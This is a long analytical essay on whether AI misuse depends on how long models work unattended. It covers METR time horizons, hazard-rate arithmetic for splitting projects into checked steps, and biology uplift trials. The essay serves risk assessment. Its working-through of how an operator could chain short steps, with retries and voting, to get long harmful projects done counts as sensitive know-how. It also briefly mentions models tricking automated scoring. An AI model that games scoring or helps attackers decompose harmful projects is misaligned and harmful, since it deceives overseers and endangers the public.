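# Does AI misuse depend on how long a model can work unattended?

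## What a time horizon measures, and what is in dispute

The time horizon of an AI model is the length of task that it completes on its own with a stated chance of success, usually 50%. Length is measured by the hours a human expert would need for the same work. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because ordinary benchmarks become too easy within a year or two and offer no common scale for weak and strong models. METR's chart of rising horizons is now a familiar way to rank models. Witkin notes in a critical essay, *Against the METR graph*, that people often share the chart while suggesting that AI will soon replace office workers or pose serious, even existential, risks. On that reading, a long horizon is a general sign of danger. Others reply that a person who wants to do harm with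 a model can keep a long task going when the model can't do so alone.

A harmless project shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a town museum wants to turn its paper catalogue into a searchable website, a job that would take a competent programmer 40 hours. The curator can give a model the whole job and come back later to a site that may or may not work. Or she can ask for help 40 times, each time with a piece that would take a programmer about an hour. She then tests each piece as it arrives, sends back what fails, reminds the model of her earlier decisions, and joins the results herself.

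To hand over the whole job, she needs a model with a horizon of about 40 hours, and even then its chance of success is no better than even. If she instead asks for the job in forty pieces, a horizon of an hour or two may be enough, provided she can tell a good piece from a bad one and has the patience.

If projects meant to injure people succeed only when a model does the whole job, a model with a short horizon is fairly safe in anyone's hands. If they can also succeed in forty pieces, like the website, the horizon is a poor guide to who could do harm with the model. The museum case may not carry over, because the curator can test a web page by opening it, while an attacker may have no safe way to find out whether a step has worked and may lack the training to judge. Only evidence can settle how much that matters, and the answer could well differ between biology and computer intrusion.

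Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system, and the operator is the person who directs the system. Autonomy risk is harm from an AI system acting in ways that no person directed or wanted. One incident can involve both, for instance if an operator sets a model on one target and the model then moves on to another without being told to. Uplift is how much more a person achieves with AI help than with the other means available, such as a search engine, a textbook or a knowledgeable friend. A model that correctly answers a dangerous question gives no uplift if the local library has the same answer. Uplift depends on both the person and the model, whereas a time horizon describes only the model, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing the two.

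### How METR arrives at the number

To measure a task's length, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years' experience, to attempt it as quickly as they can. The length is the geometric mean of the successful times. When a task has no reliable human times, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks, according to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Training a simple classifier, for example, counts as about 45 minutes of work.

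Each model then attempts the same tasks six times each. It works inside a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, stores its notes and passes work from one step to the next. Automatic checks determine whether an attempt succeeded, and human reviewers look over runs in which the model may have tricked the scoring.

This yields a success rate for every task. The rates are high for short tasks and low for long ones, and METR fits a curve to them. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the curve as a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, which one can write as

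p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, or the task length at which that chance is one half, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which (t/h)^b equals one quarter.

The two points can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, on an earlier version of the task suite. Someone who needed the model to succeed four times in five would have been limited to tasks about a tenth as long. These figures imply a b of roughly 0.6 in the formula, a gentle slope, so the model would still have finished some tasks much longer than its 50% horizon and failed some much shorter ones.

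METR's January 2026 table listed time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, and in April Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gave GPT-5 about 3 hours. METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The 95% confidence interval was 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite take a person 16 hours or more, so METR called estimates above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had.

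METR has since added longer tasks. Its update of 20 November 2026 is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That would bring the whole museum website within reach of a model working alone. The one-week figure is second-hand and round, so it is safer to treat it as an order of magnitude.

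For the same update, METR tested models on work without a checkable answer, and they did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model that can write a week's worth of code may therefore still choose badly what to work on. The curator makes that choice herself in her forty requests, so this weakness hinders her less.

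Small differences between horizons mean little. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same multiple can also represent advances of different sizes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data with a more flexible curve and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

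### What the number leaves out

Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, listed the most common misreadings in a January 2026 note for METR. Several are directly relevant to misuse.

A time horizon measures how much human labour a model can replace. Models usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 16-hour horizon does not imply a 16-hour unattended run (a stretch of work in which no person checks or corrects the model). The run might take only a few hours. A long unattended run does not imply a long horizon either. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because they could be split among many workers. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

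Under METR's definition, a harmful project that can be split into independent pieces is not a long task, so a short horizon is no obstacle to it. If the pieces depend on each other, someone has to keep track of what has already happened, but the operator can do that. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper of the same name, observed that models seemed to struggle more with stringing steps together than with the individual steps. This observation concerns models from early 2025 and presumably applies less as horizons have grown, but it explains how a person could get more out of a model than its horizon suggests by connecting the steps.

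Kwa also warns that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. METR's tasks come mostly from software and research. When it applied the same method elsewhere, horizons for mathematics were fairly similar, but those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa puts the horizon of Claude 4.5 Sonnet for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Cybersecurity is part of METR's suite, and other groups measure horizons for it separately. Laboratory biology is not among the fields METR lists, and much of it is closer to making coffee than to writing code. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing from a headline figure of 16 hours about how much of a biological project a model could carry out alone.

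Even within office work, the figure may overstate what models can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares projections from METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google have released on their internal use of AI. He finds far shorter horizons on real research tasks and attributes the gap to the messiness of real work. METR itself describes its tasks as cleaner than real jobs, so his finding is more a reason for caution about extending the measurements to messier work, which presumably includes an attacker's, than a refutation of them.

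For the museum example, the most important omission from METR's tasks is repeated contact with a person. In a note for METR, Kwa asks whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace an employee who gets ordinary feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job with no feedback at all. He says there is no right answer, because no task in the suite involves going back and forth with a human. METR's data therefore include nothing comparable to the curator's forty requests.

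Kwa doubts that there is a simple way to work out the value of assisted work from the time horizon. One would have to record how long people spend writing requests, waiting, checking the output and doing parts of the job by hand. Even if a better model needs only half as many interventions, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated, and each may take more human labour to fix. So a model with a short horizon may still be useful to an operator, and an unskilled operator may be unable to steer a model with a long horizon to a result. Consistent with this, METR tends to favour evaluations that help to assess autonomy-related risks, where no operator is there to help.

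### Three claims that people run together

People who connect time horizons with misuse may mean that misuse requires a long horizon, that a long horizon makes misuse worse, or that a long horizon is a sign that misuse is possible. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

The claim that misuse requires a long horizon is universal, so one well-documented counterexample would refute it. The best places to look for one are controlled trials, which compare people working with AI help to similar people working without it, and reconstructions of real attacks that show how the operator and the model divided the work. If people who join the steps of a task themselves gain substantial uplift from a short-horizon model, the claim is false. A trial that finds no uplift supports the claim only weakly, because the help may have failed for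 another reason, such as the model lacking the knowledge or the participants lacking the manual skill. A trial would support it more strongly if similar people failed with a short-horizon model but succeeded with a long-horizon one that had no more knowledge.

The question is how much, if at all, a long horizon worsens misuse. The curator can build one website without a long-horizon model. To build five hundred, at forty requests each, she would have to make 20,000 requests, so she would either hire helpers or look for a model that could take on whole sites. The useful comparison holds the operator's skill and resources fixed, varies how much the model does alone, and measures changes in the number of targets, the number of accomplices, the cost and the time. Records of real attacks can also help, although attackers who leave more to the model may differ in other ways from those who leave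 less.

The claim that a long horizon is a sign of possible misuse is about correlation, so it could hold even if no one ran the models unattended. The training that lengthens a model's horizon may also give it more knowledge and better reasoning, which an operator could use in short exchanges. Testing the claim would mean measuring horizon and uplift across many models to see whether they rise together. Models with short horizons that already give dangerous uplift would count against it, as would models with long horizons that give none. The short-horizon exceptions are more serious, because a developer or regulator who waited for a long horizon before adding safeguards would add them too late. One reason to expect such exceptions is that horizons differ between domains, so a ranking based mostly on software tasks could easily put models in the wrong order for biology.

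## Splitting a long project into short steps that a person checks

Suppose a model has an even chance of getting through Monday's work without a mistake that ruins the project, and the same chance on Tuesday. Its chance of getting through both days is one in four. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, applies this reasoning to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) to explain why a model that can do an eight-hour task can't manage a sixteen-hour one just by doing two in a row. The same reasoning can be used to calculate how much it helps to have a person check the work on Monday evening.

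### A constant risk of failure

Ord takes the idea of a hazard rate from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last. For an AI model, the hazard rate is the chance that it makes a fatal error in the next stretch of a task, given that it has made none so far. Ord assumes that this chance stays the same from the beginning of a task to the end. A model with horizon H then completes a task of length t with probability

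S(t) = 2^(−t/H)

where both lengths are in human-expert time. Every additional H halves the chance of success, so the horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive isotope. Someone who needs the model to succeed 80% of the time must keep to tasks about a third as long as the horizon. For 90% the limit is about a seventh of the horizon, and for 99% about a seventieth.

A constant hazard would arise if a task consisted of many small subtasks that all had to go right and the model couldn't recover from a mistake in any of them. The data fit a constant hazard fairly well. METR had put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%, a ratio of 0.25, compared with 0.32 under a constant hazard. Ord judged that his curve, which has one adjustable number instead of two, matched the results of the models METR tested about as well as METR's own curve did, though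 he ran no formal comparison. People did better on long tasks than his formula predicts. They succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. People may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or the human figures may mix people of different ability, which would also flatten the curve.

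If a model is equally likely to fail in each minute of work (a constant hazard), splitting a task into steps does not by itself raise the chance of success. A one-hour task has the same chance of success as six ten-minute tasks that all have to succeed. Any gain must come from what the operator does between steps.

### Forty steps instead of one run

A model with a 2-hour horizon might be given a 40-hour project, the same length as the museum website project. Ord doesn't work through this case, and the figures below are calculated from his formula, not measured.

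If the curator hands over the whole job, the model's chance of success is 2^(−20), or about one in a million. If she divides the job into forty one-hour steps, the model succeeds at each step 71% of the time. She checks every result and asks again when one fails, so each step takes 1.41 attempts on average and the whole project takes about 57. At 6 minutes a check, she spends a little under 6 hours checking. The model is no better than before, but a mistake now ruins only an hour of its work instead of the whole website.

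The same calculation works for any step length. Let T be the length of the project, s the length of a step and c the time that the operator needs to check one attempt. There are T/s steps, and each takes 2^(s/H) attempts on average, so the total human time is

c × (T/s) × 2^(s/H)

Checking takes more time when steps are very short, because there are so many of them, or very long, because most attempts fail. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives the best step length, s = H/ln 2, or about 1.44H. The model succeeds only 37% of the time at that length, but total checking time is at its minimum, about 1.88cT/H. In the example, the curator would ask for pieces of nearly 3 hours, make about 38 checks, and spend a little under 4 hours on them.

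Since H is in the denominator, doubling the horizon halves the human labour. No value of H makes the project impossible, but a short enough horizon can make it take an absurd amount of human time. With GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes and 6-minute checks, a 40-hour project would have taken the operator about 129 hours, more than three times what an expert would need to do the job by hand. With GPT-5's 3-hour horizon, the same project would take the operator about two and a half hours.

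Splitting saves an expert time only if handling one attempt takes less than about half the model's horizon. This limit doesn't apply to someone who couldn't do the work at all, because without the 129 tedious hours they would have no website. A longer horizon therefore saves an expert time, while a patient beginner who can check the work may have been able to finish even with the older model.

The formula assumes that a check takes the same time however long the step is, which makes long steps look better than they are. If each check instead takes 6 minutes plus another 6 minutes for every hour of work in the step, the best step for a 2-hour horizon falls to about 1.3 hours, and the curator spends about 11 hours in all. With an 8-hour horizon she spends about 7 hours. The horizon is four times as long but saves her less than 40% of her time, because someone still has to look over forty hours'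 worth of work. Where reading the output takes most of the time, longer horizons make less difference than the simple formula implies.

### What has to be true for this to work

The calculation assumes that the operator notices every failure, that each new attempt is independent of the last, that no step is beyond the model, and that no failure does permanent damage. All four assumptions are doubtful in real projects.

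METR's repeated runs are direct evidence against independence. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an earlier count that grouped the runs by model and task. In 83% of these groups, the model either succeeded every time or failed every time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. A model that fails at a task once is therefore likely to fail at it again, so asking a second time helps less than the formula implies.

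A few hard steps can take up most of an operator's time. Suppose the model succeeds 78% of the time on 36 of the curator's steps and 5% of the time on the other four. The average success rate is still 71%, but the expected number of attempts rises from 57 to about 126, and 80 of those go on the four hard steps. In the extreme case, the model always solves 71% of the steps and never solves the rest, so the curator is left with about twelve steps that retrying won't solve. She would have to split them differently, try another model or do them herself. An operator's own skill starts to matter here, because a beginner may not know how to rephrase a step or get around it.

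Once a step is down to about half an hour, splitting it further may also do little except add checks. Ord's formula predicts that a model with a 2-hour horizon will succeed at 84% of half-hour tasks and 99% of two-minute tasks. But Nguyen and Fithian found that, for METR's tasks between 2 and 30 minutes, the time a person takes is a weak guide to difficulty.

A failure that does permanent damage changes the calculation more. If a faulty program overwrites the only copy of the museum's catalogue, the curator cannot try again. Let p be the model's chance of success at a step, and let r be the chance that any given failure ends the project. The curator completes the step before a fatal failure with probability p / (p + (1 − p)r). When r is 10%, she gets through all forty steps about 20% of the time. In projects of this kind, a longer horizon saves labour and also makes her more likely to finish.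 At a horizon of 8 hours, her chance of finishing is about 70%, because the model makes fewer mistakes that could end the project.

### When the operator misses mistakes

The same formula describes an operator who can't always tell a good result from a bad one. Suppose she accepts a share m of the failed steps by mistake. The chance that a step she has accepted is actually sound is

p / (p + (1 − p)m)

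and the project works only if all forty accepted steps are sound. With one-hour steps, her chances are as follows.

| Share of failed steps she accepts | Project succeeds, 2-hour horizon | Project succeeds, 8-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 96% |
| 10% | 20% | 70% |
| 50% | 0.05% | 17% |
| 100% (no checking) | about one in a million | 3% |

An operator who catches 99 failures in 100 is likely to complete the project with either model. One who catches only half will almost certainly fail with the 2-hour model, however patient she is, because about seven of the 40 steps she accepts would be bad and she wouldn't know which.

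Shorter steps can't fully make up for an operator who misses some failures. If she misses a share m of them, then as the steps get shorter, the chance of completing a project of length T with a model of horizon H approaches 2^(−mT/H), the same as for an unattended model with a horizon of H/m. At best, an operator who misses half of all failures can make a 2-hour model perform like a 4-hour one, one who misses 10% can make it perform like a 20-hour model, and one who misses 1% can make it perform like a 200-hour model.

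In proportion, then, a longer horizon does most for people who can't check the work. Going from 2 hours to 8 raises the chances of the operator who misses half the failures more than three-hundredfold, and hardly changes those of the careful one. Counted in percentage points, the largest gain in the table goes to the operator who misses one failure in ten. In either case the claim that an attacker needs only short steps is safest for attackers who know what a correct result looks like. (The opposite mistake, rejecting a sound step, costs only time.)

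### Whether the risk falls as a task goes on

Ord changed his mind about the constant hazard in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution. This is the next simplest curve in survival analysis, and it allows the hazard to rise or fall with time. In terms of the horizon it is

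S(t) = 2^(−(t/H)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's original formula. When k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so the longer a model has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail at any given moment. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every model, mostly close to 0.6, and 0.37 for people. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout the task, but k had changed little over the years.

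Compared with a constant hazard, this makes models better at tasks longer than their horizon and worse at shorter ones. METR's curve fit slightly better than the Weibull in Hamilton's comparison. It makes both differences larger if its slope b is also 0.6, which is roughly what the published figures for Claude Opus 4.5 imply. The three curves give these results for the website and the 2-hour model, again by arithmetic.

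| Curve | Whole project unattended | One-hour step | Attempts for forty checked steps | Checking time at 6 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | about one in a million | 71% | 57 | 5.7 hours |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1.5% | 63% | 63 | 6.3 hours |
| METR's curve, b = 0.6 | 14% | 60% | 66 | 6.6 hours |

Across the three curves, estimates of what the model could do alone differ by a factor of more than 100,000, but the estimated effort of doing the job in checked steps barely changes. All three curves pass through 50% at 2 hours, so they differ little at 1 hour but can differ widely at 40 hours. Forecasts of unattended work at many times the horizon therefore depend heavily on the choice of curve, unlike forecasts of split work. Ord considers the data too thin to settle which curve is right.

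Some commentators on AI forums draw a different lesson from Hamilton's result. They argue that if a model is most likely to fail early in a task, splitting a project is worse than letting one model retry the whole job, because every step brings back the high early risk. They are right if nobody checks the steps. Forty one-hour steps, each with one attempt and a 63% chance of success, would all succeed about once in 90 million tries, while a single long run would succeed 1.5% of the time.

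But that comparison lets the long run fail and start over but gives each short step only one attempt. If both can retry, the whole run takes about 66 attempts on average, and the forty steps take about 63 in total. Each failed whole run wastes up to 40 hours' worth of work, and someone has to find out that it failed. If checking takes 6 minutes for each hour of work, the curator would spend about 260 hours checking complete websites, compared with a little over 6 hours checking pieces.

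A falling hazard does favour longer pieces. If every check took 6 minutes however long the piece was, the curator would still do best to split the job, but into about five pieces of 8 hours each, which would need about 25 attempts.

The claim also depends on the hazard falling within a single project, which METR's curve can't establish. Suppose every task has a constant hazard, low for easy tasks and high for hard ones. Models would fail nearly all the long hard tasks but still complete many of the long easy ones, so the average success rate would drop more and more slowly with length, as it would if the hazard fell during each task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. Zhao proves that any curve of METR's form with b no greater than 1 could come from such a mixture.

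Zhao then looked at repeated runs of the same task, which can help to separate the two explanations. If two runs tend to succeed or fail together, much of the variation comes from differences between tasks and less from what happens during a run. None of Zhao's main analyses showed a falling hazard. For all five of the strongest models in METR's older data, the results suggested a rising hazard, as would happen if mistakes built up. The newer data were less clear. Nine of the ten strongest models gave the same result in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on. The method also depends on assumptions that METR's data can't verify, including that a long task behaves like a short one continued for longer. Zhao's work is therefore a good reason not to rely on a falling hazard, but it gives weaker support for a rising one.

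Experiments that vary task length more directly also give mixed results. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports 23,392 runs by ten models. One of them, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks and 22% of tasks about four times as long, where a constant hazard would give 33%. The ten-model average fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, where a constant hazard would give about 34%, and it didn't fall further on the longest tasks. Neither a constant hazard nor a steadily rising one fits all of these results.

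One detail from those runs supports working in short steps whichever curve is right. The model GLM-4.5 Air stopped before completing the first subtask in 1% of short tasks and 25% of the longest. For DeepSeek V3, the share rose from 2% to 11%. The long tasks may have had harder first steps. But models may also handle a first step worse when they are given the whole project with it, and an operator would avoid that by giving them one step at a time.

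An operator who checks each step also has less need to predict how a model will behave over a long run, which is hard to do from short runs. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of 10,664 runs, success declined with length on every task that wasn't trivial for the model. Reliability that looked high at 8 steps could be falling towards zero by 32. The curator would never ask for 32 steps in a row, so the results of her first few requests are a fair sample of what she will get later.

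### Does real work split?

This arithmetic holds only if a project can be split into pieces that someone can do and check separately. *Factored Cognition* describes a research programme at Ought, a non-profit research organisation, on whether many people who each see a small part of a problem can together solve what one person would solve by thinking for a long time. In one experiment, called relay programming, participants took turns at mathematical programming puzzles in the style of Project Euler, an online collection. Each person had ten minutes, then left the code and notes for the next.

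The puzzles were hard enough to make this a real test. An early description of the game proposed a puzzle about the digits of cube numbers. The writer expected to make little progress on it in ten minutes, but thought he had a 75% chance of solving it in five hours. A relay would need thirty people to work for the same total time, and each would first have to spend part of their ten minutes reading.

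Participants later said that some of them had spent their whole turn tidying the notes and writing out clear next steps, which at least one group did as a deliberate strategy. Progress was easiest when somebody had broken the puzzle into parts that could be understood separately, but that wasn't always possible. To find a bug, for example, a newcomer often had to understand both the puzzle and earlier participants' code, which could take most of a turn. Some problems seemed impossible to solve in turns of ten minutes. These are recollections, so they are better evidence about what makes a handover difficult than about how often relays succeed.

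The curator has an easier job than the participants in the relay because she is there for the whole project and remembers it. Only the model starts afresh each time, and it can read a long set of notes in seconds. But she still has to know which of her earlier decisions matter for the next request, and the bug that involves six earlier pieces at once is as difficult for her as it was for them.

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle is at the other extreme, because it splits perfectly into short steps. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a small model solve it with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move spoils the solution. Leading models working alone could solve the puzzle with five or six disks,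 but with more their success rate fell to zero.

The researchers made a separate request to the model for every move. Each request contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the resulting position. The software collected at least three answers for each move and accepted one as soon as it had appeared three more times than any other. It threw away answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these tended to come from faulty reasoning.

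Voting is very effective when mistakes are rare and unrelated. If the model is right with probability p, and the correct answer has a single wrong competitor, the correct one wins a vote with a margin of k (here a number of votes) with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At one mistake per thousand steps, a model working without votes would be expected to make about a thousand mistakes over the whole puzzle. With a margin of three, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of no mistakes. The margin needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a project a thousand times longer needs a few more votes per step. Meyerson and colleagues ran the full puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, and it finished without an error.

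This result matters to an operator mainly because no person checked the moves. Software did all the splitting, checking and retrying, so a model with a short horizon completed an enormous task with no human labour at each step. If most harmful projects were like this puzzle, a model's horizon would be almost useless for predicting what people could do with it.

Few projects suit this method so well. Every request included the strategy, and the researchers deliberately tested only whether models could carry out a plan, not whether they could devise one. The position of the disks also gave all the information about the previous half-million moves that was needed for the next request, which is never true of a half-built website. Every move had one right answer, so the software could count identical replies, which wouldn't work with forty different but equally good designs for a search page.

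Voting also fails when the model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one, and more votes then make that wrong answer more likely to win. The mistakes weren't wholly independent even in this uniform puzzle. A few moves were much harder for the model than the rest, for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems can't be split into small enough steps, or are too hard to work out how to split. They had promising early results from having models do the splitting too, but these were on multiplying large numbers, where the parts are easy to identify.

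### What the operator has to supply

Someone who splits a long project into short steps needs a plan. The curator has to know that the catalogue must be in a database before anyone can search it, and that the web pages come later. A model can often suggest the plan. The strategy for the Towers of Hanoi was the one that models most often proposed, and instructions for building a small website are just as easy to get. Recognising a bad plan is harder, because all forty pieces can pass their checks and the website can still be useless. If there is a 30% chance that the plan is wrong, the project has at most a 70% chance of success.

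The curator also has to carry context from one step to the next. A scaffold can do the clerical part by storing notes and files and passing them to the model. She still has to decide what the next step needs, and the formula should include that time along with the time spent checking. If she needs half an hour per attempt to explain the background and look over the result, her 57 attempts take about 28 hours. A programmer who could build the site in 40 hours has little reason to work this way. Projects whose parts depend heavily on one another take a lot of time to split, even for an expert.

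Judgement is the hardest of these to replace. In software, a programmer can write tests that find many of the less obvious faults. In other fields, the result of a step may not be known for weeks. Novices in a laboratory may be unable to tell that a step has gone wrong. Attackers who use models to break into computers have had to check results that turned out to be false. An operator who can't judge the steps gains little from splitting the project. Proportionally, she also gains the most from a model that can work unattended for longer.

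## Biological misuse: trials in which people do the work

The case for ignoring time horizons is strongest in laboratory biology. A language model can't handle liquids or look after living cells, so someone using one to make a biological weapon would still have to do the physical work, stopping every so often to ask what to do next or what had gone wrong. Even if the project lasted weeks, the model would be giving a long series of short answers, each within a minute or so, many of which would take an expert only a few minutes. A model with a 16-hour horizon has no obvious advantage in this role over a model with a 1-hour horizon that knows as much biology.

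Robots could weaken this argument. If they took over most of the bench work, a model could run a long project without people, and how long it can work unattended would matter again. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests models that use tools on tasks that need both biology and programming, and the leading models already match or beat human experts. In a separate demonstration, an OpenAI model wrote and ran the instructions for a laboratory robot, which successfully completed one procedure, though that is only a small part of a project.

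The argument shows only that an attacker at a lab bench wouldn't need a model that can work alone for long. Researchers have directly tested the separate question of whether short answers can get an untrained person through a long piece of laboratory work.

### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main methods. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models. The researchers then randomly split them into two groups: 77 people could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, and 76 could use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran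 without the filters that developers add to catch dangerous requests.

The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. Their five tasks together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers told them what result to aim for but not how to reach it, and they had to choose their materials from a list that contained irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

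The main measure, which the researchers had fixed in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference is well within chance.

The trial also had too few successes to rule much out. When they planned it, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish, but the tasks turned out to be far harder than they expected. At the success rate they saw, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

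More detailed measures mostly favoured the model group. In the easiest of the three core tasks, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and that difference was statistically significant. The model group also finished this task about six days sooner. The researchers divided the work after the introductory task into 22 smaller steps, and in 21 of them a larger share of the model group than of the internet group succeeded.

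To get more from the sparse results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by 1.4. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a reduction of about a quarter, no effect, and more than a doubling. The probability of at least some benefit was about 86%. Because the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, it deserves less weight than the main measure would have had with more successes, but it is probably the best available estimate of how much step-by-step help benefited a beginner in 2025.

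The same statistical model estimated that AI models multiplied the chance of completing the whole core sequence by 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. It would therefore be a mistake to cube 1.4 and conclude that they nearly triple the chance of finishing three tasks. Applied to the internet group's 6.6% success rate, the central estimate gives about 9% and the top of the interval about 16%. Even at the top of the interval, roughly five beginners in six would have failed.

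### What the trial leaves open

The researchers did part of the operator's job by dividing the project into tasks, putting them in a workable order and saying what a good result looked like. Participants didn't have to combine the results into a finished whole. They also had a working laboratory and supplies, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and some of the tasks were simpler than their real equivalents. For these reasons, both groups probably succeeded more often than untrained people would outside the trial.

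Other features of the trial may have made the models look less useful than they could be. Forty per cent of the people with models never showed them a photograph of their work, although the models could interpret images. Participants were not allowed to study outside the sessions. The models are also now old. Four new leading models came out during the trial, according to one of its organisers, writing for METR (2026). GPT-5, which has a horizon of about three hours, became available to participants only partway through.

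The organiser's note says that the result surprised most specialists and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The trial also established how well beginners do without AI, which had been disputed, so a future trial that found a gain of, say, 15 percentage points would be easier to interpret. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters about a larger effect. They thought that if a repeat of the trial found that models made success five times as likely, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. So in their view, a lack of laboratory skill is only one of the obstacles an attacker faces.

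The trial counts somewhat against the view that misuse doesn't require a model that can work unattended for long. People could ask for help whenever they wanted and did so an average of 23 times a day, or about once every ten minutes, yet the help didn't clearly enable them to finish the work. But the trial doesn't support the opposite view either, because it compared people with and without models, not people using long-horizon and short-horizon models. More unattended hours would also probably have done little to improve anyone's manual skill.

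The trial also provides no evidence about people who already have laboratory experience. The METR note calls for studies of whether AI helps teams of experts with new designs. These would be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit, success in original research is harder to define, and the research needs closer oversight.

### Larger gains on a screen

Trials that stop at a written plan or an answer on a screen are easier to run, and their results have changed over time. RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran one of the first in 2024. It compared teams that planned a hypothetical attack using a model and the web with teams that had only the web. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials of this kind for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, reports that RAND's trial had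 15 teams and found no significant difference (p = 0.64). The models RAND used are long obsolete, so the study is now of historical interest. In 2025, Anthropic reported that people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as a comparison group in its own planning trial. The two trials differed in scoring and participants, so the change in results doesn't measure progress.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) followed in February 2026 and was much broader. The researchers worked mainly at Scale AI, which supplies data for training models, and SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks. "In silico" means on a computer, and "dual-use" research could serve good or harmful ends. The 57 novices in the study worked on eight sets of problems, some multiple-choice and some requiring hours of programming. Ten came from fields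 such as English and philosophy, and answered questions with and without models in turn. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and most did a single long task, either with models or without them. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding problems.

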